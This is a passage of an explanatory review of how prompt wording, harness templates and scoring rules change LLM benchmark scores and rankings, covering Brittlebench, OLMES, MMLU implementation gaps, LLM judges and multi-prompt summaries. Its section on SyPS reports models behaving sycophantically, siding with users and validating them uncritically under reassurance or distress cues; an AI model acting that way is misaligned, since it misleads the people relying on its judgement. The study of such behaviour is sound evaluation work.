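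When Zhu and colleagues excluded the prompts that people had rejected, the average PDR fell only from 0.33 to 0.31 for BertAttack and from 0.31 to 0.29 for TextFooler. This is better evidence than the 85 per cent figure because it suggests that changed meanings caused only a small part of the loss. The evidence is weaker than it could be, however, because the paper doesn't explain how they used a study of 100 prompts to filter all 4,788.

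Nalbandyan and colleagues avoided the problem by writing ten ordinary prompts and giving the same ten to every model. They tested nine open models on three sets of hard questions. Although none of the prompts was designed to do harm, the gap between a model's best and worst prompt on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, ranged from 1.3 to 15.2 points, depending on the model.

However, these ten prompts differ in more than wording. Some ask for a chain of thought and others don't, so part of the gap comes from the prompting method. Nalbandyan and colleagues left one prompt out of the analysis because it sharply lowered every model's accuracy on two of the three datasets. That prompt told the model to reply with only a single letter, so accuracy probably fell because the models couldn't reason first.

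### Brittlebench and the variance of a score

Brittlebench, by Romanou and colleagues, takes a similar approach, and its latest version dates from October 2026. It tests every model with the same 15 kinds of change, rather than searching for harmful edits, which removes the unfairness in GPT-4's earlier result. The tests cover six multiple-choice benchmarks and are run with lm-eval. Brittlebench also changes the test question itself, whereas PromptRobust changed only the text around it.

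The changes fall into four groups:

- Word-level changes include typos, missing small words, extra spaces, and words that have been merged or split.
- Padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the text.
- Augmentation includes adding a persona or an emotional appeal.
- Paraphrasing uses GPT-4o to change the words, the sentence structure, or whatever it likes.

The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, over the six benchmarks for one change from each of three groups. All the open models in the table were tested zero-shot.

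| Model | Original | Typos | Quotation marks | New sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 74.4 | 76.8 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 64.7 | 73.2 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 74.0 | 76.9 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 58.9 | 59.8 | 65.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 34.2 | 21.9 | 45.3 |

Rephrasing a question properly made little difference to most of these models' scores, and the smallest model even improved. GPT-5 was the exception, losing more than five points. The large losses came mainly from typos and stray characters. In the typo test, each word had a 50% chance of being misspelled, and few users write that badly. Adding five quotation marks to each end of the text is more worrying, because it halved the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B while leaving every word intact.

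The paper gives two figures for the largest loss, 12 per cent in the abstract and about 21 per cent in the conclusion, and both are still in the latest version. The higher one matches the 21.6 points that Llama 3.1 8B lost to quotation marks. The lower one is close to the 12.2 points that GPT-5 lost to word-level changes on a subset of three benchmarks. Both are too low, because Qwen3-8B lost 27.3 points to quotation marks with few-shot prompts.

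The finding that a single change alters the ranking of models in 63 per cent of cases comes from the six open models alone. It counts any change in their order, even two neighbours swapping places. Rank correlation, which is 1 when the order stays the same, measures how large the changes were. With six models, one swap of neighbours gives 0.94. Adding spaces around punctuation gave an average of 0.91, roughly the effect of one such swap, while line breaks changed the order much more, giving 0.63.

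Romanou and colleagues also ask how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the items and how much from the changes in wording. Let $Y$ be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, $D$ the item and $P$ the version of the input. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y\mid D]\big)}_{\text{item difficulty}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y\mid D)\big]}_{\text{prompt variation}}$$

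The first term is large when the model reliably gets some items right and others wrong, and the second is large when its answers to the same item switch between right and wrong across versions. Here is an invented example with four items in four versions each.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Item B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
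| Item C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Item D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Half of the 16 answers are right, so the total variance is 0.25. The four item averages have a variance of 0.125. The variance within an item is 0 for A and B and 0.25 for C and D, so it also averages 0.125. Prompt variation therefore accounts for half of the total, even though the model scores 50 per cent on every version.

The paper's best-known result is that changes in wording account for up to half of a model's variance. The share was about half for most of the open models and above a quarter for the two commercial models. This means that many individual answers are unstable, not that rewording can halve the score, which may or may not change when the answers do.

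Even these shares are upper limits, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version of each item only once. Their calculation therefore counts answers that would have changed on a second run anyway as effects of the wording. They assume such changes are rare because they kept randomness low, but this is harder to be sure of with commercial models. The share also depends on which changes are in the set. Leaving out the one involving quotation marks would probably make several models look steadier.

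The check that edits preserve meaning is more thorough than PromptRobust's. Three experts and a GPT-5 judge examined the four riskiest kinds of word-level change, and the judge flagged only five cases in 2,400 where the edit had damaged information needed for the answer. But the experts and the judge had the original next to the altered version, which makes a badly misspelled question easier to read than it is alone.

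The definition of "same meaning" works less well outside multiple choice. In HumanEval, a programming test, the model continues a piece of code. Word-level changes cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2 to 0.9 per cent, largely because models copied the broken spacing into their own code, writing "numbe r" for "number". The logic was often right, but the program wouldn't run. A user could reasonably call that a failure, but it is weak evidence of whether the model understood the task.

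Asking for a chain of thought didn't help much either. For Claude Opus 4.5, it reduced the average loss from the most damaging word-level changes from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Some of the sensitivity in all these studies may come from the scoring rather than the models. *Flaw or Artifact?*, by Hua, Tang and colleagues, tests this possibility.

### Synonyms against sentence structure

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, separated two kinds of rewording that most studies mix. One version of each item replaces words with synonyms, and the other keeps the words but changes the grammar, for example from active to passive. They had a Llama model write both versions and tested 23 models on MMLU, on SQuAD, where the model finds an answer in a Wikipedia passage, and on AMEGA, a set of open questions about clinical cases.

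| Benchmark | Loss from synonyms | Loss from new structure | Rank agreement, synonyms | Rank agreement, structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy, per cent) | 7.72 | 1.64 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD (F1, per cent) | 3.38 | 2.72 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA (points out of 50) | 1.25 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Synonyms lowered scores more on all three, as word-level attacks had in PromptRobust. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on familiar words than on an abstract grasp of language. But the two treatments weren't equally strong, because the synonym version could change words throughout an item, while the grammatical version changed only the main clause of a sentence, and only where the grammar allowed it.

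Another problem is that the synonym versions replaced some technical terms, although the instructions had told the Llama model to leave them alone. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The right option is "Hierarchy of needs", the standard name of the theory. In the synonym version it became "Ladder of necessities", and "Expectancy-value" became "Anticipation-benefit". A psychology student might hesitate over the new version too, because the question partly tests whether one knows the name.

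This may be why the results look so different from Brittlebench's, where replacing words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.1 points and Qwen3-32B's by 0.5. About 98 per cent of the human ratings of paraphrases in Brittlebench were 4 or 5 out of 5. The two studies used different models and benchmarks, so the comparison is loose. Still, a researcher who reports that rewording lowers a score by eight points should show readers a good sample of the rewordings.

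MMLU had by far the largest loss from synonyms, but its ranking of models hardly changed, because most models lost a similar amount. Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two rankings by comparing every pair of models. With 23 models there are 253 pairs, so a tau of 0.98 means that two or three pairs changed order, and a tau of 0.87 means that about 16 did. This is compatible with Brittlebench's 63 per cent, which counts a ranking as changed even if only two pairs swap. The swaps matter to someone choosing between two closely matched models, but they don't move a weak model up among the strong ones.

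Kostić and colleagues also found that larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss, and describe them as less robust on that task. But Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.3 70B are about equally robust when measured by PDR. The 3B model fell by 7.0 points from 58.0 and the 70B model by 9.3 points from 80.4, which gives both a PDR of about 0.12. The smallest model in the study started at 13.3 per cent, which is worse than guessing, so it had no above-chance accuracy to lose. On SQuAD and AMEGA, the larger models lost less even when the loss is measured in points.

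### When there is no correct answer

Alignment tests examine how a model behaves, for instance whether it flatters users or makes defensible ethical choices. Many of their items have no reference answer, so accuracy cannot be calculated for them. PDR also suits rare behaviour poorly. If a model lies in 1 per cent of conversations with one wording and 3 per cent with another, the PDR is −2, though the rate has risen by only two percentage points.

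One solution is to measure whether a model's answers agree with each other. *What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica et al., 2025) defines sensitivity as the change in a model's predictions across rephrasings, which can be measured without knowing the correct answers. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2025) applies the idea to ethical decisions by 23 models. It compares answers to positive and negative forms of the same question, adjusting for the fact that they should be opposite. A model that answers "yes" to "Should the doctor tell the patient?" ought to answer "no" to "Should the doctor keep it from the patient?" If it answers "yes" to both, its decision depends on the phrasing, whatever the doctor should do.

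In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or validate them uncritically. They used personal dilemmas, posts by people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong, and statements that rest on unsupported assumptions. They tested nine open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on eight versions of each. One version was neutral. Six opened with a line in which the user sounds confident, hesitant or distressed, asks for reassurance, reports that others agree, or invites another view. The eighth told the model to judge independently.

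Every reply gets a label, 1 for sycophantic and 0 for not. The sensitivity score for an item is the share of version pairs whose labels differ. Eight versions make 28 pairs. If only one version gets a sycophantic reply, seven pairs differ and the score is 0.25. If four do, 16 pairs differ and the score is 0.57, the highest possible.

Requests for reassurance and signs of distress often made the models more sycophantic, while the instruction to judge independently tended to make them less so. A model's sycophancy with the neutral prompt didn't determine how much rewording changed it. On the personal dilemmas, most models sided with the user in every version, so their scores were stable but poor, as can also happen with accuracy. The models agreed less overall with the statements that contained unsupported assumptions, but their agreement often shifted more between versions.

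These versions change what the prompt says, so they are not paraphrases, and Huang and colleagues don't treat them as such. A user who expresses distress gives the model new information, and a kinder tone would be reasonable. The test is whether the judgement also changes. The version that asks for independent judgement changes the instruction itself, so a model that responds to it is doing what the user asked. Including that version in the sensitivity score counts following an instruction as instability.

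Labelling errors can also raise the sensitivity score. For the personal dilemmas, GPT-4 decided which replies were sycophantic, and it agreed with human labels 86.4 per cent of the time. If the other 13.6 per cent were independent random errors, about 23 per cent of pairs of replies that deserved the same label would get different ones ($2\times0.136\times0.864$), and a perfectly steady model would have a sensitivity score of 0.23. Real errors probably repeat across similar replies, which would make the effect smaller. The unsupported statements don't have this problem, because the model answers "agree" or "disagree".

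A useful control is to run the neutral prompt several times, label the replies in the same way, and see how often they differ. Only variation beyond that level can count as an effect of the wording.

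## Fixing the template, answer extraction and scoring

Rewording a prompt can lower a model's score without making its answers worse, because the harness may not recognise a correct answer in an unfamiliar form. Besides the instruction, whoever sets up a harness has to choose:

- the layout, which includes the word before the question ("Question:" or "Q:"), the answer labels ("A." or "(A)") and the spacing
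- the number of worked examples, which ones to use and their order
- for a chat model, how to divide the prompt into messages
- the decoding settings, such as the temperature, the maximum reply length and any string at which the model must stop
- how to find the answer in the reply
- whether to score the text the model writes or the probability it gives each option

Even a space can matter. Most models encode a letter at the start of a line as a different token from the same letter after a space, so the "B" that labels an option may be a different token from the "B" the model has to produce.

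### One question, three scoring rules

*OLMES*, the standard from the Allen Institute for AI, includes a school science question about which material makes up most of Earth's core. The options are A (basalt), B (iron), C (magma) and D (quartz). Suppose the prompt ends with "Answer:" and a model assigns these invented probabilities to the next token.

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| The | 0.40 |
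| B | 0.25 |
| C | 0.20 |
| A | 0.06 |
| D | 0.04 |
| Anything else | 0.05 |

If the harness compares only the probabilities of the four answer letters, B has the highest and the model scores a point. If the harness instead checks the model's most probable token against the reference answer, that token is "The" and the model scores nothing, although it might have continued with "answer is B".

A harness can also compare whole answers by multiplying the probability of each letter by the probability of the text that follows it. Suppose the model gives "B" a probability of 0.25 and "C" 0.2, then gives "iron" 0.5 after "B." and "magma" 0.8 after "C.". "B. iron" gets 0.125 and "C. magma" gets 0.16, so the harness records magma as the model's answer.

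### Three versions of MMLU

In 2023 all three rules were in use for MMLU. Users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that LLaMA, then the leaderboard's top model, scored much lower there than in its developers' paper. The leaderboard ran lm-eval, while LLaMA's developers had adapted the MMLU team's original code. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared these two implementations and HELM's on the same models. The original code compared the four letters, HELM checked the generated text, and lm-eval compared whole answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent for seven of the eight models.

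| Model | Original | HELM | lm-eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

LLaMA-65B led Falcon-40B by almost 8 points with the original code but trailed it by about 4 in lm-eval. The weakest models, which scored close to chance when they had to choose a letter, gained 7 to 10 points in lm-eval.

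The original code and HELM never differ by more than 2.4 points, even though they use different rules. All three implementations put five worked examples before each question, and these show the right form of answer, which makes a model less likely to write "The" or anything else that isn't a letter. The disagreement in the worked item above was therefore probably rare here.

It is harder to say how much of lm-eval's gap came from its scoring rule, because its prompts also left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices". A user in a Hugging Face discussion thread also reported that a tokenisation fault in the leaderboard's version of lm-eval had disadvantaged LLaMA models, and that their scores looked normal after two fixes. Such a fault would help to explain why LLaMA-65B lost 15 points between the original code and lm-eval, while Falcon-40B lost only 3.

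Contributors to lm-eval rewrote its MMLU test to match the original, and Hugging Face began rescoring the leaderboard but didn't say which scoring rule was best. Comparing only the probabilities of the four answer letters rules out every other reply, which may help weak models too much. This method also requires access to a model's probabilities, which commercial providers don't always offer.

The problem came back in a different form a year later. According to Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), companies were reporting MMLU scores obtained with non-standard prompting techniques. CRFM, the Stanford centre that runs HELM, responded with a leaderboard that used simple, uniform prompts and published every raw prompt and prediction.

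### What the standards fix

Lm-eval's default settings and HELM's uniform prompts fix many formatting and scoring choices. *OLMES* also gives a reason for each of its choices, so other teams have grounds to adopt them.

Its developers collected published scores on ARC Challenge to show why this was needed. Llama 2 13B's scores ranged from 48.8 to 67.6 per cent. Llama 3 8B scored 60.2 on Hugging Face's leaderboard, which used the cloze style, where the options are hidden, and 78.6 in its own developers' documentation, which used the multiple-choice style. Both tests used 25 worked examples. Llama 3 8B was level with Llama 2 13B on the leaderboard but 11 points ahead in the figures from Llama 3's developers.

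OLMES covers ten multiple-choice benchmarks and is meant for base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. It fixes the prompt, including a space before each answer label that solves the token problem described above. It also fixes five worked examples per benchmark, which its developers chose by hand so that the correct answers are spread over the options. For most benchmarks with more than 1,500 items, it specifies a random sample of 1,000 and the seed for drawing it.

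For the cloze style, OLMES also specifies how to adjust the probabilities. Without an adjustment, short and common answers have an advantage. On some benchmarks it divides the logarithm of the probability by the number of characters in the answer. On three others, including ARC Challenge, it compares the probability of answer $a$ after question $q$ with its probability after the word "Answer:" alone:

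$$\text{score}(a)=\ln\frac{P(a\mid q)}{P(a\mid \text{“Answer:”})}$$

Suppose a model gives "bathtub" a probability of 0.004 after the question and 0.001 without it, and gives "whirlpool bath" 0.002 after the question and 0.0001 without it. The question makes "bathtub" 4 times as likely and "whirlpool bath" 20 times as likely, so the harness selects "whirlpool bath".

OLMES runs each model in both the multiple-choice and cloze styles and keeps the better score. Weak models often can't use lettered options. One of the institute's own models, OLMo-7B-0424, still scored at chance level in the multiple-choice style until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, though its cloze scores were already rising. Strong models do worse in the cloze style. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7 per cent on ARC Challenge with lettered options and 69.0 per cent in the cloze style. Keeping the better score gives each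 model a fair test of its knowledge, but neighbouring scores in an OLMES table may come from different styles. The table marks which style each score comes from.

The standard's developers published it in 2024 and left four things for future work: generated answers, chain of thought, answer extraction and how to divide chat prompts into messages. An evaluator comparing commercial chat models has to decide how to handle most of these.

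Lm-eval remains in wide use, and Romanou and colleagues built Brittlebench on it.

### The case that prompt sensitivity is an artefact

If scoring rules can change a ranking, they might also account for much of the reported prompt sensitivity. Hua and colleagues tested this in 2025 by scoring models both with conventional rules and with another language model as the judge.

They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). ARC Challenge, OpenBookQA and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) were multiple-choice, while NarrativeQA (questions about stories), MATH and SimpleQA (short factual questions) needed written answers. Each of the six benchmarks had 12 templates. They limited randomness by having the models always output the most probable token.

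The conventional rule for the multiple-choice benchmarks compared the probabilities of the options and worked only for the open models. NarrativeQA's rule counted the words an answer shared with the reference, so "Fifty years" got only half marks when the reference was "50 years". For MATH, a program simplified the formulas and checked whether they were equivalent. The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, took the question, the reference answer and the model's reply as input and labelled the two answers as matching or not.

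The biggest change was for Gemma 2 on ARC Challenge. Under the conventional rule, its accuracy ran from 25 to 90 per cent depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with 0.5 points under the judge. The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the judge, but 12 scores with that range must have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points, so the true range was probably 1.7 points.

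Hua and colleagues also ranked the models separately for each template and averaged the rank correlation over all pairs of templates.

| Benchmark | Conventional rule | Judge, same models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | – |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
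| SimpleQA | – | – | 0.81 |

For NarrativeQA, the paper's text gives 0.40 under the conventional rule, but its table gives 0.59. Agreement rises under the judge whichever figure is correct.

They conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of scoring, and several other results support them. MATH had a good conventional rule, and its rankings were just as stable under that rule as under the judge. Llama 2 7B, an older model, showed the same pattern as the newer ones: its standard deviation fell from 14 points to under 2 with the judge. Three students also marked 3,600 of the replies by hand, and their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.)

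### What remains when the scoring is lenient

The conventional rule for multiple choice was a weak baseline. Five of the 12 templates told the model to answer in a set phrase, such as "I have chosen option" followed by its choice. If the harness compared the probabilities of the option letters immediately after such a prompt, it was scoring answers that broke the instruction. Gemma 2's lowest score was 25 per cent, which is what guessing would give.

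The comparison also changed both the scoring method and the output being scored, because the conventional rule used probabilities and the judge used generated replies. A simple program that searched the generated replies for a letter might have removed much of the variation too. *ABCD* (2026) used text patterns to extract answers in this way on MMLU-Pro. The first pattern found an answer in more than 95 per cent of replies for most models, but in only 70 to 80 per cent for two DeepSeek models, so the same extractor can still work better for some models than for others.

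The rankings also look less stable when the comparison uses the same models throughout. For GPQA, the increase from 0.15 to 0.90 comes partly from including three commercial models only when the judge does the scoring. With the four open models alone, agreement reaches only 0.50. Two rankings of four models have a correlation of 0.8 if they differ by one swap of neighbours, and 0.6 if both the top two and the bottom two change places. An average of 0.50 means the order still depended heavily on the template. The four models may have been close in ability on GPQA, but an evaluator choosing between them would still get an order that depends on the template.

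The students' marks provide the clearest evidence that some sensitivity is real. For each benchmark they marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The share of questions on which the model was either right every time or wrong every time was:

- SimpleQA 88 per cent
- ARC Challenge 86
- OpenBookQA 80
- MATH 68
- NarrativeQA 66
- GPQA Diamond 52

Gemma 2 was right with some templates and wrong with others on almost half of the GPQA questions. People marked these answers, so rigid matching can't be the cause. The test is strict, because one different result in 12 is enough to count a question as unstable. This instability is consistent with the stable averages, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Hua and colleagues have a strong case that poor scoring exaggerates a template's effect on average accuracy, but their evidence doesn't show that a model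 answers the same question equally well under every template.

Later work doesn't settle how large the remaining effect is. Romanou and colleagues found sensitivity in newer models, but they asked for an answer letter and didn't rescore the replies with a judge. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) used lenient extraction and still found that scores didn't transfer reliably. However, moving from an API to a chatbot can change much more than the wording of a prompt.

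Lenient scoring doesn't always change the comparison either. In *Knowledge Extraction on Semi-Structured Content* (2025), scoring with a language model generally gave higher marks than checking for the reference answer in the first 50 tokens of the reply, but both methods led to the same conclusions about relative performance.

### The judge has a prompt too

A judge can also miss failures that matter to a user. If a program needs a bare letter and the model writes a paragraph, the program breaks, but the judge may mark the answer correct. Rigid scoring is the better test for that use, while a judge is better for measuring whether the answer is right regardless of format.

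Early LLM judges could be worse than simple rules at extracting answers. In *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2024), ChatGPT extracted the right letter from 66.4 per cent of replies, compared with 95 per cent for a rule-based script. ChatGPT sometimes answered the question itself instead of reporting the other model's answer.

More recent studies often combine pattern matching with extraction by a language model, but in different ways. *Promptception* (2025) tried patterns first and sent GPT-4o mini only the replies where they failed. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* ran both methods on every multiple-choice reply and used the language model's result whenever there was one. When the two methods extract different answers, these procedures can give the same reply different scores.

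LLM judges now make few mistakes when they have the reference answer, but their prompts affect which kinds of mistakes they make. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models mark 600 answers to very difficult questions, using three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. The 60 combinations were 96.5 per cent accurate on average. Wrong answers that the judge had accepted made up 81.3 per cent of the errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4 per cent with the longest.

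That difference is large enough to affect a close comparison. At 96.5 per cent accuracy, a judge makes 21 errors on 600 answers. With the short prompt, it would accept about 17 wrong answers and reject 4 right ones, raising the measured score by about 2.2 points. With the long prompt, the two kinds of error would nearly cancel, raising the score by about 0.2 points. This assumes equal accuracy for both prompts, which is close to what Vaugrante and Hagendorff found. Their accuracy figure may be too high, though, because they took the judges' verdict as the correct label whenever at least 90 per cent of the combinations agreed. A mistake that nearly all the judges shared would therefore count as correct.

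If a study uses one judge with one prompt throughout, constant leniency raises all its scores without creating differences between templates. But it distorts comparisons between studies that use different judges. Leniency can also distort comparisons within a study if some templates produce vaguer replies and the judge tends to mark vague replies as correct.

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured how often a judge's verdict changes when only the wording of its instruction changes. They gave 25 judges 880 items. In one pair of instructions, the first asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and the second whether it was "accurate". Each judge also saw the same instruction twice, to measure how often its verdict changed without any rewording. With that rate subtracted, rewording changed about 6 in 100 verdicts on factual statements and 18 in 100 when the judge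 rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5.

They present the study partly as a reply to Hua and colleagues, since a judge that removes one source of prompt sensitivity may introduce another. But the study's judges had to assess whether a statement was true without a reference answer, whereas Hua and colleagues gave their judges one, which makes the task much easier. Nobody independently checked that the paired instructions had the same meaning.

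Hua and colleagues tried a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, on ARC Challenge, and it made almost no difference for six of the seven models. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose measured sensitivity (the standard deviation across templates) was 0.5 points with the GPT judge and 2.0 when Gemini marked its own answers.

### Recording the settings

Since different uses call for different scoring rules, another approach is to let the rules vary and record which one produced each score. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, launched a shared format for this in February 2026. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the format and a public database that already held results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

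Each record lists who ran the test, which model they used and how they accessed it, the generation settings, and what the score means, including whether higher or lower is better. An optional file holds the individual prompts, replies and scores, which would let another researcher rescore the same replies with a different rule or judge. Converters translate results into this format from HELM, lm-eval and Inspect AI, the UK AI Security Institute's harness.

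The database contains MMLU scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA-65B. Neither is an error, and the metadata show that they came from different harnesses.

Many records are far less informative. Batzner and colleagues found 31 reporting formats among their sources. When each format was weighted equally, only 23 per cent of results gave the temperature, and the same share gave the maximum reply length. The standard accepts incomplete records because requiring every field would shut out valuable data, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. A result can therefore follow the standard and still omit the settings a reader needs to compare it with another.

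Drupal, an open-source web publishing project outside the coalition, plans to store its AI evaluations in the format. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how to display a score on a model's public page with a link to the full record.

Batzner and colleagues also used the format to check whether they could reproduce published HELM results. They reran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared the scores item by item. On one benchmark, the order of the data had changed, so the same HELM recipe selected different items and the scores couldn't be compared. On another, the official replies from the Pythia model were empty and had scored zero, while the new run produced text and some correct answers. On a third, about 92 per cent of the scores matched, and the rest probably differed because of random sampling. The saved replies showed these differences,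 but Batzner and colleagues point out that it isn't always possible to find the cause from a record that lacks details of how the model was run.

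## Scoring a model over many prompts

Fixing or recording every setting lets another team reproduce a score, but that score is for one prompt, and a different prompt might rank the models differently. Some researchers therefore test each model with a large set of prompts and report a summary of the results. They must then decide which prompts to include and what to calculate from the scores.

### The case against a single prompt

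Moran Mizrahi and colleagues argued for this approach in *State of What Art?*, using 39 tasks. Ten came from LMentry, a set of simple language exercises such as writing a word without a given letter. Another 15 came from BIG-bench Hard and 14 from BIG-bench Lite, both selections from BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks.

For LMentry and BIG-bench Hard, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote about 5,000 instructions, some by rephrasing the originals and others from its own descriptions of the tasks. An annotator read them all and accepted 90 per cent for LMentry and 84 per cent for BIG-bench Hard. A second annotator checked a sample of 375. The team then ran 16 open models on LMentry and the 11 largest of them on BIG-bench Hard, using up to 100 items per task, which produced about 6.5 million results. They also tested four OpenAI models on a smaller scale, bringing the total to 20 models.

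Each prompt ranks the models, and Kendall's $W$ measures how well all the rankings for a task agree. With $m$ prompts and $n$ models, let $R_i$ be the sum of model $i$'s ranks and $\bar R$ the average of those sums. $W$ takes the spread of the sums, $V$, and divides it by the largest spread possible:

$$W=\frac{V}{V_{\max}},\qquad V=\sum_{i}(R_i-\bar R)^2,\qquad V_{\max}=\frac{m^2\,n\,(n^2-1)}{12}$$

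If every prompt gives the same ranking, the rank sums are as far apart as possible and $W$ is 1. If the rankings cancel out, the sums are equal and $W$ is 0. In the opening example, model B beats model A with two prompts and loses with the third, so the rank sums are 4 and 5 and $W$ is 0.11. With hundreds of prompts, $W$ is almost the same as the average rank correlation between pairs of prompts.

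On the LMentry tasks, $W$ ranged from 0.27 to 0.54, so the order of the models depended heavily on the prompt. Agreement was higher on BIG-bench Hard, at 0.63 to 0.87. For BIG-bench Lite, the team used 7 to 12 instructions per task that other researchers had written by hand after the models were trained. $W$ ranged from 0.32 to 0.91 on these tasks, so the order was unstable with human-written instructions as well as with those written by GPT-3.5.

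The paper's most striking examples are weaker evidence than $W$, which uses all the prompts. On one BIG-bench Hard task, a model called T0pp came first of 11 with one prompt and ninth with another. On 15 of the 25 tasks with generated prompts, at least one pair of prompts produced rankings that disagreed more than they agreed. With 200 prompts there are 19,900 pairs, so the most discordant pair will disagree strongly even if most pairs agree fairly well.

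Some very small edits also had very large effects on accuracy, shown here in per cent.

| Model | Task | Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | Write a word without a given letter | "excludes" becomes "lacks" | 19 | 81 |
| Falcon-7B | Write a word without a given letter | "contain" becomes "have" | 81 | 19 |
| text-davinci-002 | Choose which of two words rhymes | comma becomes colon | 8 | 85 |
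| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Choose the longer of two words | quotation marks added | 4 | 70 |

The scores on the letter task are all multiples of 1/26, which suggests the task has one item for each letter of the alphabet. A change from 19 to 81 per cent would then mean 16 more correct answers.

In the last two rows the model chooses between two words, so guessing should get about half right. Scores of 8 and 4 per cent suggest that the scoring script couldn't parse many of the replies. The BIG-bench tasks used exact string matching, which is also strict. Hua and colleagues' objection to rigid scoring therefore applies here, and some of the changes in ranking probably reflect the format of the replies rather than their content.

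### Four summaries of the same scores

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right summary depends on who will use it, and they define four. Using $S(m,p)$ as before for the score of model $m$ with prompt $p$, and a set of $K$ prompts:

$$\mathrm{MaxP}=\max_p S(m,p)\qquad \mathrm{AvgP}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_p S(m,p)$$

$$\mathrm{Sat}=1-(\mathrm{MaxP}-\mathrm{AvgP})\qquad \mathrm{CPS}=\mathrm{Sat}\times\mathrm{MaxP}$$

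The maximum is for people building a product, as in the opening example, and the average is for model developers. Saturation measures how close a model's average comes to its best. The combined performance score (CPS) is for people choosing a model for many applications or for a chatbot whose users write their own prompts. In both cases, the model has to perform well and consistently across prompts.

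Here are the results for the two models in the opening example.

| | Maximum | Average | Saturation | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.696 |
| Model B | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.698 |

A has the higher maximum, and B leads on the other three measures, though only slightly on the combined score. A real model's scores can differ much more from one measure to another. On LMentry's rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B shared the highest maximum, 0.74, but averaged only 0.17 and 0.15. A developer who had found the right prompt could use either model, but a chatbot's users would mostly get wrong answers.

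The combined score can fall when a model improves on one prompt and gets no worse on the others. Suppose a model averages 0.40 over 100 prompts and scores 0.80 on its best one, so its combined score is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If its score on that prompt rises to 0.90 and nothing else changes, the average rises to 0.401, but the combined score falls to 0.501 × 0.9 = 0.45. Reporting the maximum and the average separately is safer.

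Adding prompts can raise the maximum score but never lower it, so two teams can compare their maxima only if they searched the same set of prompts. Mizrahi and colleagues advise checking the highest-scoring prompt on new items.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) proposes three ways to score each item across its wordings. The first counts an item only if the model gets it right in every wording, the second averages over the wordings, and the third counts an item if the model gets it right in at least one. In the four-item example from the discussion of Brittlebench, where the model scored 50 per cent with every wording, these scores would be 25, 50 and 75 per cent. The gap between them shows instability that can't be seen in the overall score.

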